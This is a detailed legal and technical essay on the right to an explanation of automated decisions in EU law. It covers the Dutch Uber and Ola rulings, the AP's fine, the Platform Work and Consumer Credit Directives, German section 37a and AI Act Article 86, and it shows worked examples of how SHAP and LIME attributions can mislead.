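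The Amsterdam ruling partly answers a question that *SCHUFA* left open eight months later, about how to treat a firm that scores people itself and has an employee sign the result. The judges did not need to decide whether the software's flag was itself a decision, because they could look at what the employees did and disregard the review if it added nothing. Uber also had to supply the evidence that its review was real, which makes sense because only Uber could know. The Nuremberg court, by contrast, later left a SCHUFA claimant to prove what had happened inside a bank.

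### What the companies had to explain

The court ordered Uber and Ola to disclose the factors they had considered in the decision and each factor's "weight" on an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for the decision. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the purpose was to let drivers reasonably challenge their dismissal. Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the cases, reports in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023) that Ola also had to disclose driver profiles and the tags it had attached to them.

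The phrase about weights is nearly the same as one in Advocate General Pikamäe's Opinion in *SCHUFA* of 16 March 2023, less than three weeks earlier, and the judges very likely took it from him. Aggregate weights can mislead an individual driver. Suppose that, averaged over all drivers, a fraud score depends 60% on unusual detours and 40% on cancelled rides. A driver who never takes detours would learn from these figures that detours matter most, even though he lost his account only because of cancelled rides. He therefore needs the second half of the order, the reasons in his own case, at least as much as the weights.

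The companies argued that their fraud detection was a trade secret and that drivers who understood it would get around it. The Dutch law that implements the GDPR lets a controller refuse access to protect the rights and freedoms of others, but only as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the court also weighed secrecy against the harm of dismissing and disciplining workers without explanation.

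### Did the companies comply?

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had carried out the April order for one of three drivers. For the other two, one from the UK and one from Portugal, Uber had sent more information about its human review but nothing about the automated flags that had triggered it. Uber also argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected this and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately" withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model. Penalties of 4,000 euros a day had reached 584,000 euros by then, and she refused to cap them.

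Uber had explained the wrong procedure. It described its human review, which the Court of Appeal dismissed as symbolic. The Court of Justice later required controllers to explain what they "actually applied". A company that insists that human reviewers make its decisions will tend to make this mistake. Even after the Court of Appeal's ruling, Uber told TechCrunch that the court had confirmed its human teams carried out the reviews.

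The third driver received an explanation that the judge found clear and sufficient for the time being. TechCrunch's *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) gives its content. An automated rule had looked at:

- the number of cancelled rides for which he received a cancellation fee
- the number of rides he performed
- the ratio between the two in a given period

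The driver had collected a disproportionate number of cancellation fees in a short time, which the rule flagged as possible fraud. He wanted to know the limit. The judge agreed with Uber that it could keep the limit secret, because drivers could otherwise commit fraud while staying just below it.

This is the most concrete example of a sufficient explanation in the Dutch cases, and it is short. It contains no weights, which is reasonable for a rule that compares one ratio with one limit. The driver can check whether Uber counted his rides correctly and explain why so many passengers cancelled, but he cannot check whether he was over the limit.

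Keeping the limit secret also conflicts with giving counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice named in 2025 as one possible method. Suppose the rule flags a driver when his paid cancellations exceed 20% of the rides he performed that week, and he had 12 cancellations and 40 rides. The explanation that he would not have been flagged with 8 cancellations is short and true, but it reveals the limit.

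Credit scoring has less of this problem, because an applicant who learns the lender's cut-off and pays off a debt to reach it becomes a better risk. A fraudulent driver who learns the limit only becomes harder to catch, which is a good reason to keep the limit secret but does not justify withholding the factors as well. If Uber claimed the limit as a trade secret today, it would have to disclose the limit to the court, which could then at least check whether the driver had exceeded it.

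The October ruling did not concern Ola, and it is unclear whether Ola complied with the order against it or whether Uber eventually satisfied the other two drivers. The judge also did not consider whether any of the three drivers had committed fraud, and after more than two years of litigation they were still arguing over the information they needed to dispute that allegation.

### How the orders compare with *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

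The Amsterdam judges anticipated the core of the Court of Justice's later ruling. They required the reasons for the individual decision, which Wachter and colleagues had thought Article 15 did not cover, and they tied this duty to the driver's ability to contest his dismissal. They also refused to let trade secrecy defeat the whole request. The Dutch provision on secrets already required a proportionality test in each case, so it did not have the fault for which the Court of Justice rejected the Austrian provision. The Court of Justice added the procedure for checking a claim of secrecy.

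The Dutch court required more information about weights than the Court of Justice did. The Court of Justice did not adopt Pikamäe's formula, and the German Federal Court of Justice came close to it only in October 2026. A Dutch driver can still rely on the 2023 judgments to ask for weights, because the Court of Justice left national courts room to treat them as relevant.

The Vienna court believed that it could not enforce "meaningful information" until an expert had turned the phrase into an exact list. The Amsterdam order was nearly as general, requiring factors, aggregate weights and understandable reasons, but the district court enforced it by comparing what Uber had sent each driver with what he needed to know. The comparison was easy for the two drivers who had learned nothing about the flags. A dispute over an explanation of a model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to settle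 this way, and the penalty would keep accruing while the court decided whether the company had done enough.

### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

The drivers in these cases wanted information, but the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), later examined whether Uber could let software make such decisions at all. Its investigation began with a complaint that a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, made to the French regulator in 2020 on behalf of 171 French drivers. The AP took over because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. The AP announced the fine on 21 August 2026.

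The conduct dates from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems automatically suspended accounts flagged for suspected fraud, for example when a driver appeared to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them. They also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the AP, removed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention". That makes this case simpler than the one in the Court of Appeal, where there were human reviewers.

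The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on automated decisions in Article 22 and had not informed drivers about its automated decision-making as fully as Article 13 requires. The official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives no detail on what the information lacked. The duty to inform arises when the controller collects the data, so a driver should have known about the software before it suspended him. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the AP considers that a message telling a driver that Uber has deactivated his account does not fulfil this duty.

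In December 2023 the AP fined Uber 10 million euros for transparency failures, partly because it offered drivers its guidance notes only in English (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). Such notes, however complete, do not meet the GDPR's intelligibility requirement for a French driver.

The AP says Uber has stopped the conduct. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Uber disputes some of the facts, saying that its suspensions for fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters, 2026). It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it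 is weak evidence of how many drivers the software affected between 2018 and 2022. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

If Uber proves that somebody reviewed the permanent deactivations, the court will have to examine what the reviewer did. The Dutch regulator, the AP, published draft guidance on such reviews in March 2025. It says reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when the case calls for it. In April 2026 the AP published a draft on the right to an explanation, covering trade secrets and the boundary between general and specific explanations.

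A better explanation would not have changed the finding against Uber under Article 22. A company whose software dismisses a driver breaks the ban unless one of the exceptions applies, even if it tells him exactly why.

### Fares and ride allocation

The next large Dutch case is a class action against Uber over the processes that the Court of Appeal treated as decisions in 2023 but for which the AP did not punish Uber. The foundation WIE International claims that Uber's automated fares and ride allocation breach Article 22 and that Uber tells drivers too little about them. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. The consultancy Oxera, working for the foundation, preliminarily estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data now earn less per hour, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year.

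If the drivers win, fares would be harder to explain in practice than deactivations, because Uber closes an account once but sets a fare for every ride. It could hardly send a separate explanation each time, and a general description of its pricing would not tell a driver why he received 9 euros for a trip that had paid 12 the week before. The 2023 standard suggests a compromise in which Uber gives every driver the factors and their aggregate weight, and gives the reasons for a particular fare on request. The EU's directive on platform work has its own rules for such systems.

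## Do other European laws ask for a different explanation?

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through apps a right to an explanation of any decision "taken or supported by an automated decision-making system". The GDPR's right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the Amsterdam judges had to determine whether two employees in Krakow had really made any decisions. Under the directive, a driver doesn't have to show that a decision was fully automated to get an explanation. The directive also explicitly covers the pricing of individual assignments, so a driver can ask why a trip paid 9 euros.

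A directive binds governments, which must turn it into national law. The deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. Three other provisions entitle people to explanations, and each differs from the GDPR.

| Rule | Who must explain | Which decisions | What the explanation covers | Since when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | 2018 |
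| Platform Work Directive, Articles 9 and 11 | The platform | "taken or supported" by an automated system | "facts, circumstances and reasons" | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the credit check, including its logic and risks | 20 November 2026 |
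| Section 37a, German Federal Data Protection Act | Whoever calculates the score | No decision needed, on the wording | Data, weighting and meaning of the score | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system | "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken" | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 |

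### Decisions in which a person took part

Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if a loan officer's own judgement takes the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The applicant can ask the lender to explain the check and its effect on the decision, give her own view, and ask the lender to review the check and the decision. If the lender rejects her, it must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

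The directive covers consumer loans but not mortgages. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report on the German law that implements the directive, it also covers "buy now, pay later" purchases for the first time. The directive would not have helped CK, because its definition of credit excludes contracts for continuing services paid in instalments, such as phone contracts.

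Under *SCHUFA* the credit agency must explain its score, but the directive requires the lender to explain the logic of the automated processing. A lender that buys scores will need information from the agency to give a complete explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that people make with the help of a machine. It applies when a "deployer", an organisation using an AI system under its own authority, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

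The word "deployer" could reopen the gap that *SCHUFA* closed. If an agency runs the AI system and sells the score to a bank, the agency is the deployer but the bank takes the decision, so neither clearly fills both roles. A court could follow *SCHUFA* and treat the score as the agency's decision when the bank draws strongly on it. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* proposes using that test for another part of the AI Act, but no court has applied it there.

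### Is a general account enough?

Under the Platform Work Directive, drivers get both kinds of explanation. The platform must tell them in advance the main parameters its systems use and their relative importance. When it makes a decision about a particular driver, it must explain it on request and give him a contact person with whom he can discuss the facts. If it suspends his account, it must send him written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. He can then ask for a review and must get a reply within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account.

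The Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to provide much the same in 2023, but the drivers had to litigate for two years to get that order. The directive's duty to name the main parameters clearly covers the ratio of paid cancellations to rides, but probably does not cover the exact ratio at which the software flags a driver, which Uber kept secret.

Article 86 requires an account of the individual decision but little about the model. A bank could tell the applicant that an AI system had estimated her risk, that this estimate was the main reason for the refusal, and that her income had not changed the result. That would describe the system's role and the decision's main elements without mentioning her unpaid debt. Under the Court of Justice's reading of the GDPR, the bank would have to tell her which of her data it used and how it reached the result.

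*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that an explanation under Article 86 must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Court of Justice used the same purpose to interpret the GDPR in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so it could well accept the argument. If it did, the bank's answer would not contain enough information.

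Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution for AlgoSoc written before the AI Act's adoption, Article 86 may add little if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but it is still useful. It matters most where neither the GDPR nor a special directive provides this right, for example when a recruiter rejects a candidate after looking at an AI ranking.

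### Germany's new rule on scores

Section 37a replaced section 31, the provision whose validity the Court of Justice had left open in *SCHUFA*. It authorises two kinds of score as an exception to the ban on automated decisions: scores that predict behaviour for a decision about a contract, and credit agencies' scores of a person's ability and willingness to pay. In the text that the committee recommended in April 2026, anyone who calculates such a score must tell the person, on request:

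- which of her personal data and which criteria it used
- the weighting of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria that influence the score most, relative to each other
- how much the particular score tells a reader (its *Aussagekraft*)
- which scores it calculated and who received them

The German legislature now expressly requires weights, which the Court of Justice never did, and section 37a contains no exception for trade secrets. But the word *Gewichtung* (weighting) leaves open whether the agency has to give numbers or only a ranking. The Dresden court faces the same question under the GDPR.

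Section 37a does not mention a refusal, whereas under the Karlsruhe judgments of October 2026 the right to an explanation under the GDPR depends on a harmful decision. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage could therefore ask how an agency weighs her data before any bank sees her score. She might also ask about her base score, because the section's second kind of score does not depend on a contract.

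SCHUFA could object that the GDPR lets national law authorise automated decisions and add safeguards to them, but does not clearly let it regulate scores that nobody acts on. If a court agreed, the new right would cover only cases where the Karlsruhe judgments already grant one.

Section 37a also bans certain data from scores, including age, sex, name, address data, information from social networks and payments into and out of bank accounts. Date of birth, address and sex, the three items the Vienna expert listed for CK, would all be banned. An applicant who finds her date of birth on the list of data therefore has a reason to contest the score, even if she doesn't understand the formula.

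In other respects the section requires less than the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden did in OQ's case. An agency need not say why a criterion predicts payment or how different data would change the score, and the section does not expressly require it to explain why a particular person's data earned a poor rating. A refused applicant can still rely on the GDPR for that explanation, because a national law that authorises automated decisions may not take away the rights the GDPR guarantees.

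The agency must keep the information needed for its answer for one year. According to the Deutscher Bundestag report, businesses saw this as the only substantial new requirement, because they already handled such requests. Their claim is hard to reconcile with SCHUFA's letters of 2023, which gave ratings without weights. The storage duty also does not clearly cover the model, which an expert would need to rerun an old score.

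### Has Article 86 started to apply?

The Commission's Digital Omnibus has two main proposals, and only the one on the AI Act has become law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports a final vote in June 2026 of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most rules on high-risk systems were due to start.

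The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). But the postponement concerns Chapter III, sections 1 to 3 of the Act (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Before the change, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*). The Commission's version of the text as of 27 July 2026 shows no amendment to the article (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*).

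Read literally, then, Article 86 has applied since August. A bank would answer that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed section 1, and that Article 86 therefore has nothing to apply to yet. Its opponent could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The bank's reading fits the purpose of the delay better, but that purpose is no reason to make a refused applicant wait for an explanation that needs no technical standards.

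Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules on them start to apply, until their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

### The Bulgarian phone bills

The first questions about Article 86 to reach the Court of Justice concerned phone bills. The mobile operator Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer, FB, who had not paid. FB argued that Yettel's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Official Journal of the EU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) reproduces the 17 questions that the Sofia District Court referred in November 2024. They include whether a customer may learn which algorithm calculates his invoices and what goes into it, and whether a judge may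 demand the source code.

It is unclear how that reference ended. The Sofia court sent another in the same dispute in July 2025, and the Court of Justice rejected it on 18 December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026)). EU Law Radar lists a further Bulgarian reference on Article 86 as pending. It concerns an expert report produced with the help of software in a dispute between two insurers. One of its ten questions is whether a court may ask about provisions that do not yet apply.

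Article 86 would probably not help FB, since Annex III does not list billing. An explanation also might not be what he needs most. Several of the questions concern a charge for ending the contract early, based on the standard monthly fee although the parties had agreed on a lower promotional one. Suppose the standard fee is 25 euros, the promotional fee is 15, and ten months remain. If the company claims the difference, it charges 10 × 10 = 100 euros, a calculation anyone can follow. The customer objects that the company had no right to charge it, which is a question of consumer contract law.

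### What the Omnibus could still change in the GDPR

The second proposal, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027. The Parliament must first settle many amendments, more than 1,000 of which the privacy organisation noyb analysed for its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament.

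Two parts of the Commission's proposal matter for explanations. The first would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. More firms could then automate decisions lawfully, but they would still have to explain them, because the Commission left the duty in Article 15(1)(h) in place. An early draft from the governments, which EDRi analysed, appeared to drop this change. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a later draft in which recital 38 again refers to a right not to be subject to automated processing.

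The other change could do more damage. The Commission wants controllers to be able to refuse an access request, or charge for it, when the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting her data. The Uber and Ola drivers wanted their data partly to prove that they were employees, and a company could call that an abuse. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal weakens workers' data rights. A request that helps someone contest an automated decision should be safe, since the Court of Justice regards that as the main purpose of the explanation. A request that also prepares a lawsuit about wages would be easier to challenge as an abuse.

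### One refused loan under every rule

Suppose the applicant from the invented example applies to a German bank for a loan in December 2026. The bank buys her score of 0.71 from an agency that uses an AI system. Somebody else's debt has lowered that score. A bank employee looks at the score and her payslips, notes that the bank's cut-off is 0.80, and refuses the loan.

The German law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive gives her a claim against the bank regardless of how much the employee contributed to the refusal. The bank should tell her about the score and the cut-off, explain how they affected it, and review the decision if she asks. The bank knows her score was 0.09 too low, but it has to ask the agency why.

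She can also write to the agency under section 37a, without mentioning the refusal. The agency has to list the data it used, so she finds the default that is not hers. It also has to say how heavily defaults weigh, so she learns that the error is worth pursuing. She may have a second objection, because the model uses the number of years at her address and section 37a bans address data. Whether the length of a stay counts as address data is debatable.

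The GDPR gives her the explanation of her own result. She can use the presumption from the October judgments against the agency, since the bank refused her soon after it received the score. Against the bank, she would have to show that the employee's review was a formality. If he approves a fair number of people below the cut-off after reading their payslips, she will probably lose that argument, and it will also be harder for her to hold the agency responsible for the decision.

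The AI Act adds the least, because the bank can dispute the date, deny that it is the deployer, and point out that the credit rules already entitle her to an explanation. The Platform Work Directive does not apply to a loan.

If the bank had refused her in October 2026, before the new credit rules took effect, her right to an explanation would have depended almost entirely on the GDPR, and therefore on how much the employee had relied on the score.

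## Can feature attribution supply the explanation the courts describe?

Courts in Amsterdam, Wiesbaden and Karlsruhe have all told firms to say something about how heavily each factor counted. Feature attribution software, which is older than these rulings, takes one result of a model and gives each input a share of it. The two best-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), work on almost any model without access to its inner workings. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used such methods in their daily work, partly to explain models to customers and managers.

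### How LIME and SHAP divide a result

LIME, by Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, approximates a model's behaviour for people similar to one applicant. The software invents such people, for example with a slightly higher income or one default fewer, and runs the model on each of them. It then fits a linear formula to the results, with one weight per feature, and presents the weights as the explanation. The explanation therefore describes a formula that the lender never used. The formula matches the model more closely in some cases than in others, but the software can measure the gap as the average squared difference between their outputs for the invented people.

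SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings when its members achieve more together than alone. His method takes every order in which the members could join, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages the amounts. In SHAP the features are the team. The winnings are the difference between the person's score and that of a baseline, a reference customer or group of customers. All features start at their baseline values, and the software switches them to the person's own values one at a time. If the model has d features, the share of feature j is

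share(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the person's values and the rest have baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when j switches to the person's value after the features in S have switched. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, this proportion is 1/3 when j comes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two sets that contain one feature. The shares always add up to the person's score minus the baseline's.

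### One refusal, two accounts

Take another invented lender, which scores applicants with the formula

f = 1.0 − 1.2D − 0.5K + 0.1H

where D is the number of past defaults, K the number of credit card applications in the last year and H the years of credit history. The lender refuses anyone with a score below 0. An applicant with one default, two card applications and four years of history gets 1.0 − 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.4 = −0.8, so the lender refuses her.

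This formula only adds its terms, so the order in which features are switched makes no difference. Each share is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the baseline's. The lender's customers average 0.2 defaults, 0.6 card applications and 12 years of history, which gives a score of 1.66. Its newer customers average the same number of defaults and applications but only 3 years of history, which gives a score of 0.76.

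| | Her value | Share against the average customer | Share against newer customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past defaults | 1 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Card applications | 2 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Years of credit history | 4 | −0.80 | +0.10 |
| Total | | −2.46 | −1.56 |

In the first account, her short credit history of four years is the second most important reason for the refusal, but in the second it counts in her favour. Both accounts are correct for the same person and model. The Wiesbaden court wanted SCHUFA to rank the factors in OQ's score by influence. Asked to do the same, this lender could truthfully rank credit history second or leave it off the list of reasons.

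Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in simulated credit records. One applicant had a recent serious payment default and was using 53% of the available credit. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the default was the main reason for the low score. The main reason became the heavy use of credit when they instead used passing applicants with more similar payment histories, who used 27% of their credit on average.

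American law gives lenders some guidance on whom to compare a refused applicant with. Regulation B contains the US rules on explaining credit refusals. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, its official commentary describes comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. None of the European judgments on scoring gives such guidance.

How a firm stores its data also changes the shares. Suppose the lender records the default in two columns, one for the unpaid bill and one for the debt collector's notice, and gives each a weight of −0.6. The applicant's score is still −0.8, but against the average customer each column gets only −0.48, and credit history moves to the top of the list. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports a milder version on real census data, where grouping ages into ranges before the explanation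 made age look less important for the same person. A firm can at least prevent the splitting by treating columns that describe one fact as a single feature, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with a card's balance, its limit and the ratio between them.

### The requirements that attribution can meet

Attribution satisfies several of the Court of Justice's seven requirements fairly easily. It covers the result in the individual case, which meets requirement 3. A ranked list of reasons is short and contains no formula, which suits requirements 4 and 5, although most people cannot interpret a value such as "−0.96" until the firm explains the scale. SHAP runs on models of any complexity, so a firm that uses it cannot cite complexity as an excuse under requirement 6.

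Requirement 7 applies when a firm tells a person one result and uses another, as Dun & Bradstreet seems to have done with CK. SHAP helps here because the baseline's score and the shares add up to the person's score. If the firm discloses both, the person can check the total against the score the lender received. A dishonest firm could invent shares with the right total, but an explanation of the wrong calculation would usually fail this check.

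Because shares add up, a firm can also combine them. An agency with 250 criteria could sum their shares within each type of data, roughly the level of detail the Karlsruhe court had in mind for SCHUFA. Uber could average the size of the shares over all drivers to produce the kind of figures the Amsterdam court ordered.

Feature attribution alone can fail requirement 2, that the person can understand which of her data the firm used. In the invented case, if the baseline customer also had four years of credit history, the share of history would be zero, and a letter listing only the reasons with non-zero shares would omit data that the lender used. A letter could also name data that played no part. One version of SHAP fills in the missing features according to how they normally occur together, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses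 earlier research which found that this version can give a large share to a feature the model ignores. A separate list of all the data used solves both problems.

Attribution also doesn't show why a fact should matter, which the Wiesbaden court wanted SCHUFA to explain. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises research showing that SHAP, LIME and other methods assign importance to variables that have no statistical link with the outcome. Such variables can still improve a model's predictions. Suppose repayment depends on what a salary will buy, and salaries in expensive cities are higher by just enough to cover the rent. Rent levels alone then don't predict repayment, but a model that uses both figures will count high rents against an applicant to adjust for her higher salary. The attribution for her city's rents would be negative, and she would probably conclude that the lender thinks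 people there do not pay their debts.

### Does it describe what the firm "actually applied"?

Requirement 1, to explain the procedure and principles the firm actually applied, is the hardest to meet, because an attribution may be a calculation about the model that does not describe how the model works.

Suppose the invented lender subtracts another 0.6 from anyone who has both a default and at least two recent card applications. The applicant's score falls to −1.4. A comparison customer with the same four years of history but no default and no applications scores 1.4. Adding the default to that customer's record first lowers the score by 1.2, and then adding the applications lowers it by 1.6. In the opposite order, the applications lower it by 1.0 and the default by 1.8. SHAP averages the two orders, giving −1.5 for the default and −1.3 for the applications.

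Neither number appears in the lender's formula, and no one could guess from them that the lender makes an extra deduction for the combination. They are also poor guides to what would help her, since clearing the default would raise her score by 1.8. The shares divide the blame fairly, which is all Shapley's method is designed to do. The letter could explain the lender's principle, the extra deduction, in one more sentence.

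When a model has hundreds of interacting features, no such sentence is available, and firms give only the shares. The invented case shows that shares can add up to the result and still leave out the rule that decided it. Some researchers nevertheless think the shares are enough. For a fraud detection system, *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends SHAP as the permanent explanation method, because its mathematical properties make for "defensible audit trails under GDPR Article 22". One of those properties is that the shares add up to the result, which an audit trail needs.

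### Different methods, different reasons

Attribution methods can disagree about the same decision, which suggests that they do not simply report what the model did. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into methods that disagreed. One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal. In the first, a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, and in the second it counted towards approval.

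Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by applying six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models trained on four datasets, one of which contains 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network that predicted criminal reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The disagreement was worse on the German loan data, perhaps because it has twenty features, and was at least as bad for neural networks as for simple logistic models. They also surveyed practitioners, showing them conflicting explanations and asking which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

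Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME would show that each extra year of history adds 0.1 to the invented applicant's score, while SHAP would show that her history lowers her score by 0.80 compared with the average customer. An expert can reconcile the two, but an applicant who receives only one has no way of knowing that the other exists.

The same method can also give different reasons for the same decision. A model with many features has too many possible sets of them for SHAP to go through, so the software usually works with samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the person fixed and ran SHAP five times for each person, each time with a new random sample of 100 baseline customers. They tested five types of model on four datasets, two of them about credit. In their leading example,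 the top three reasons for a refused loan in the first run were the amount, the applicant's existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, they were her savings, her current account and her credit history, although the model was confident in its prediction.

Confidence did not guarantee stable explanations in general either. Replacing the baseline customers with a few typical profiles made the reruns more consistent, but the results could differ greatly from those based on the whole customer base. An agency could therefore get the same wrong explanation every time.

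This problem has a practical solution, at least for firms that answer individual requests. One of the experiments took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases, or about ten seconds per person. If the time grows in proportion to the baseline, using 10,000 customers instead of 100 would take about a quarter of an hour per person, which is reasonable for a decision about a loan. For models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, a variant called TreeSHAP calculates the shares exactly for a given baseline. Neither solution determines which baseline to use.

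### Explanations that a firm can steer

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest firm could manipulate the explanations these methods produce. Both methods test a model on made-up people, who often have combinations of age, income and debts that hardly occur in reality. A firm can build a model that detects these people and judges them by a harmless rule while judging real applicants by another, so that the explanation describes only the harmless rule.

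This is a more sophisticated form of CK's problem, and it also complicates the work of a court's expert. Changing only the applicant's postcode creates a made-up person too, so the expert would also have to look for real applicants who differ little except in their postcode.

Most firms would never go that far, but they can still influence the explanation by choosing the baseline. *RelShap* (2026) cites work by Laberge and colleagues in which a manipulated or heavily skewed baseline substantially distorted SHAP's results, but says the choice hardly matters as long as the baseline resembles the model's training data. That makes accidental distortion less of a concern, but a lender could reasonably choose newer customers as the baseline, and in the invented case this turned a reason for refusal into a point in the applicant's favour. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tested attribution methods on data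 where the correct answer is known, found that no method was best in all settings. It suggests that software should show users which method it applied and how accurate that method was in tests.

### What the impossibility results prove

Improving the methods that produce these disagreements would not solve the whole problem, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Their proof covers all methods with two properties: the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and when a model merely adds separate functions of its features, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties.

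Someone might use a share to infer how the model behaves near a particular person, for instance whether a slightly longer credit history would raise her score. The proof shows that, for models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, any share is compatible with any behaviour near that person. Inferences from the share alone may therefore be no better than random guesses.

Suppose two lenders each score an applicant with four years of credit history 0.8 lower than a customer with 12 years. At the first lender, the score rises steadily with each year of history. At the second, it dips between the fourth and sixth years and then rises more steeply. Compared with that customer, the applicant's credit history is assigned −0.80 at both lenders, but waiting another year would raise her score at the first and lower it at the second.

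A proof about all possible models may not apply to the ones firms use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications, and tested whether the shares showed which way the output would move when a feature changed. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near a given input, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data like that used by lenders, but nobody could tell in advance when they would. Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs answered the question reliably but slowly.

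A defender of SHAP can object that the Court of Justice requires firms to explain how they reached a result, while the experiments test predictions about other results. But applicants will make such predictions anyway. Someone who reads that card applications lowered her score by 0.70 will assume that she would have scored 0.70 more without them, and nothing in the letter corrects that assumption. In the invented case, she would have scored 1.0 more.

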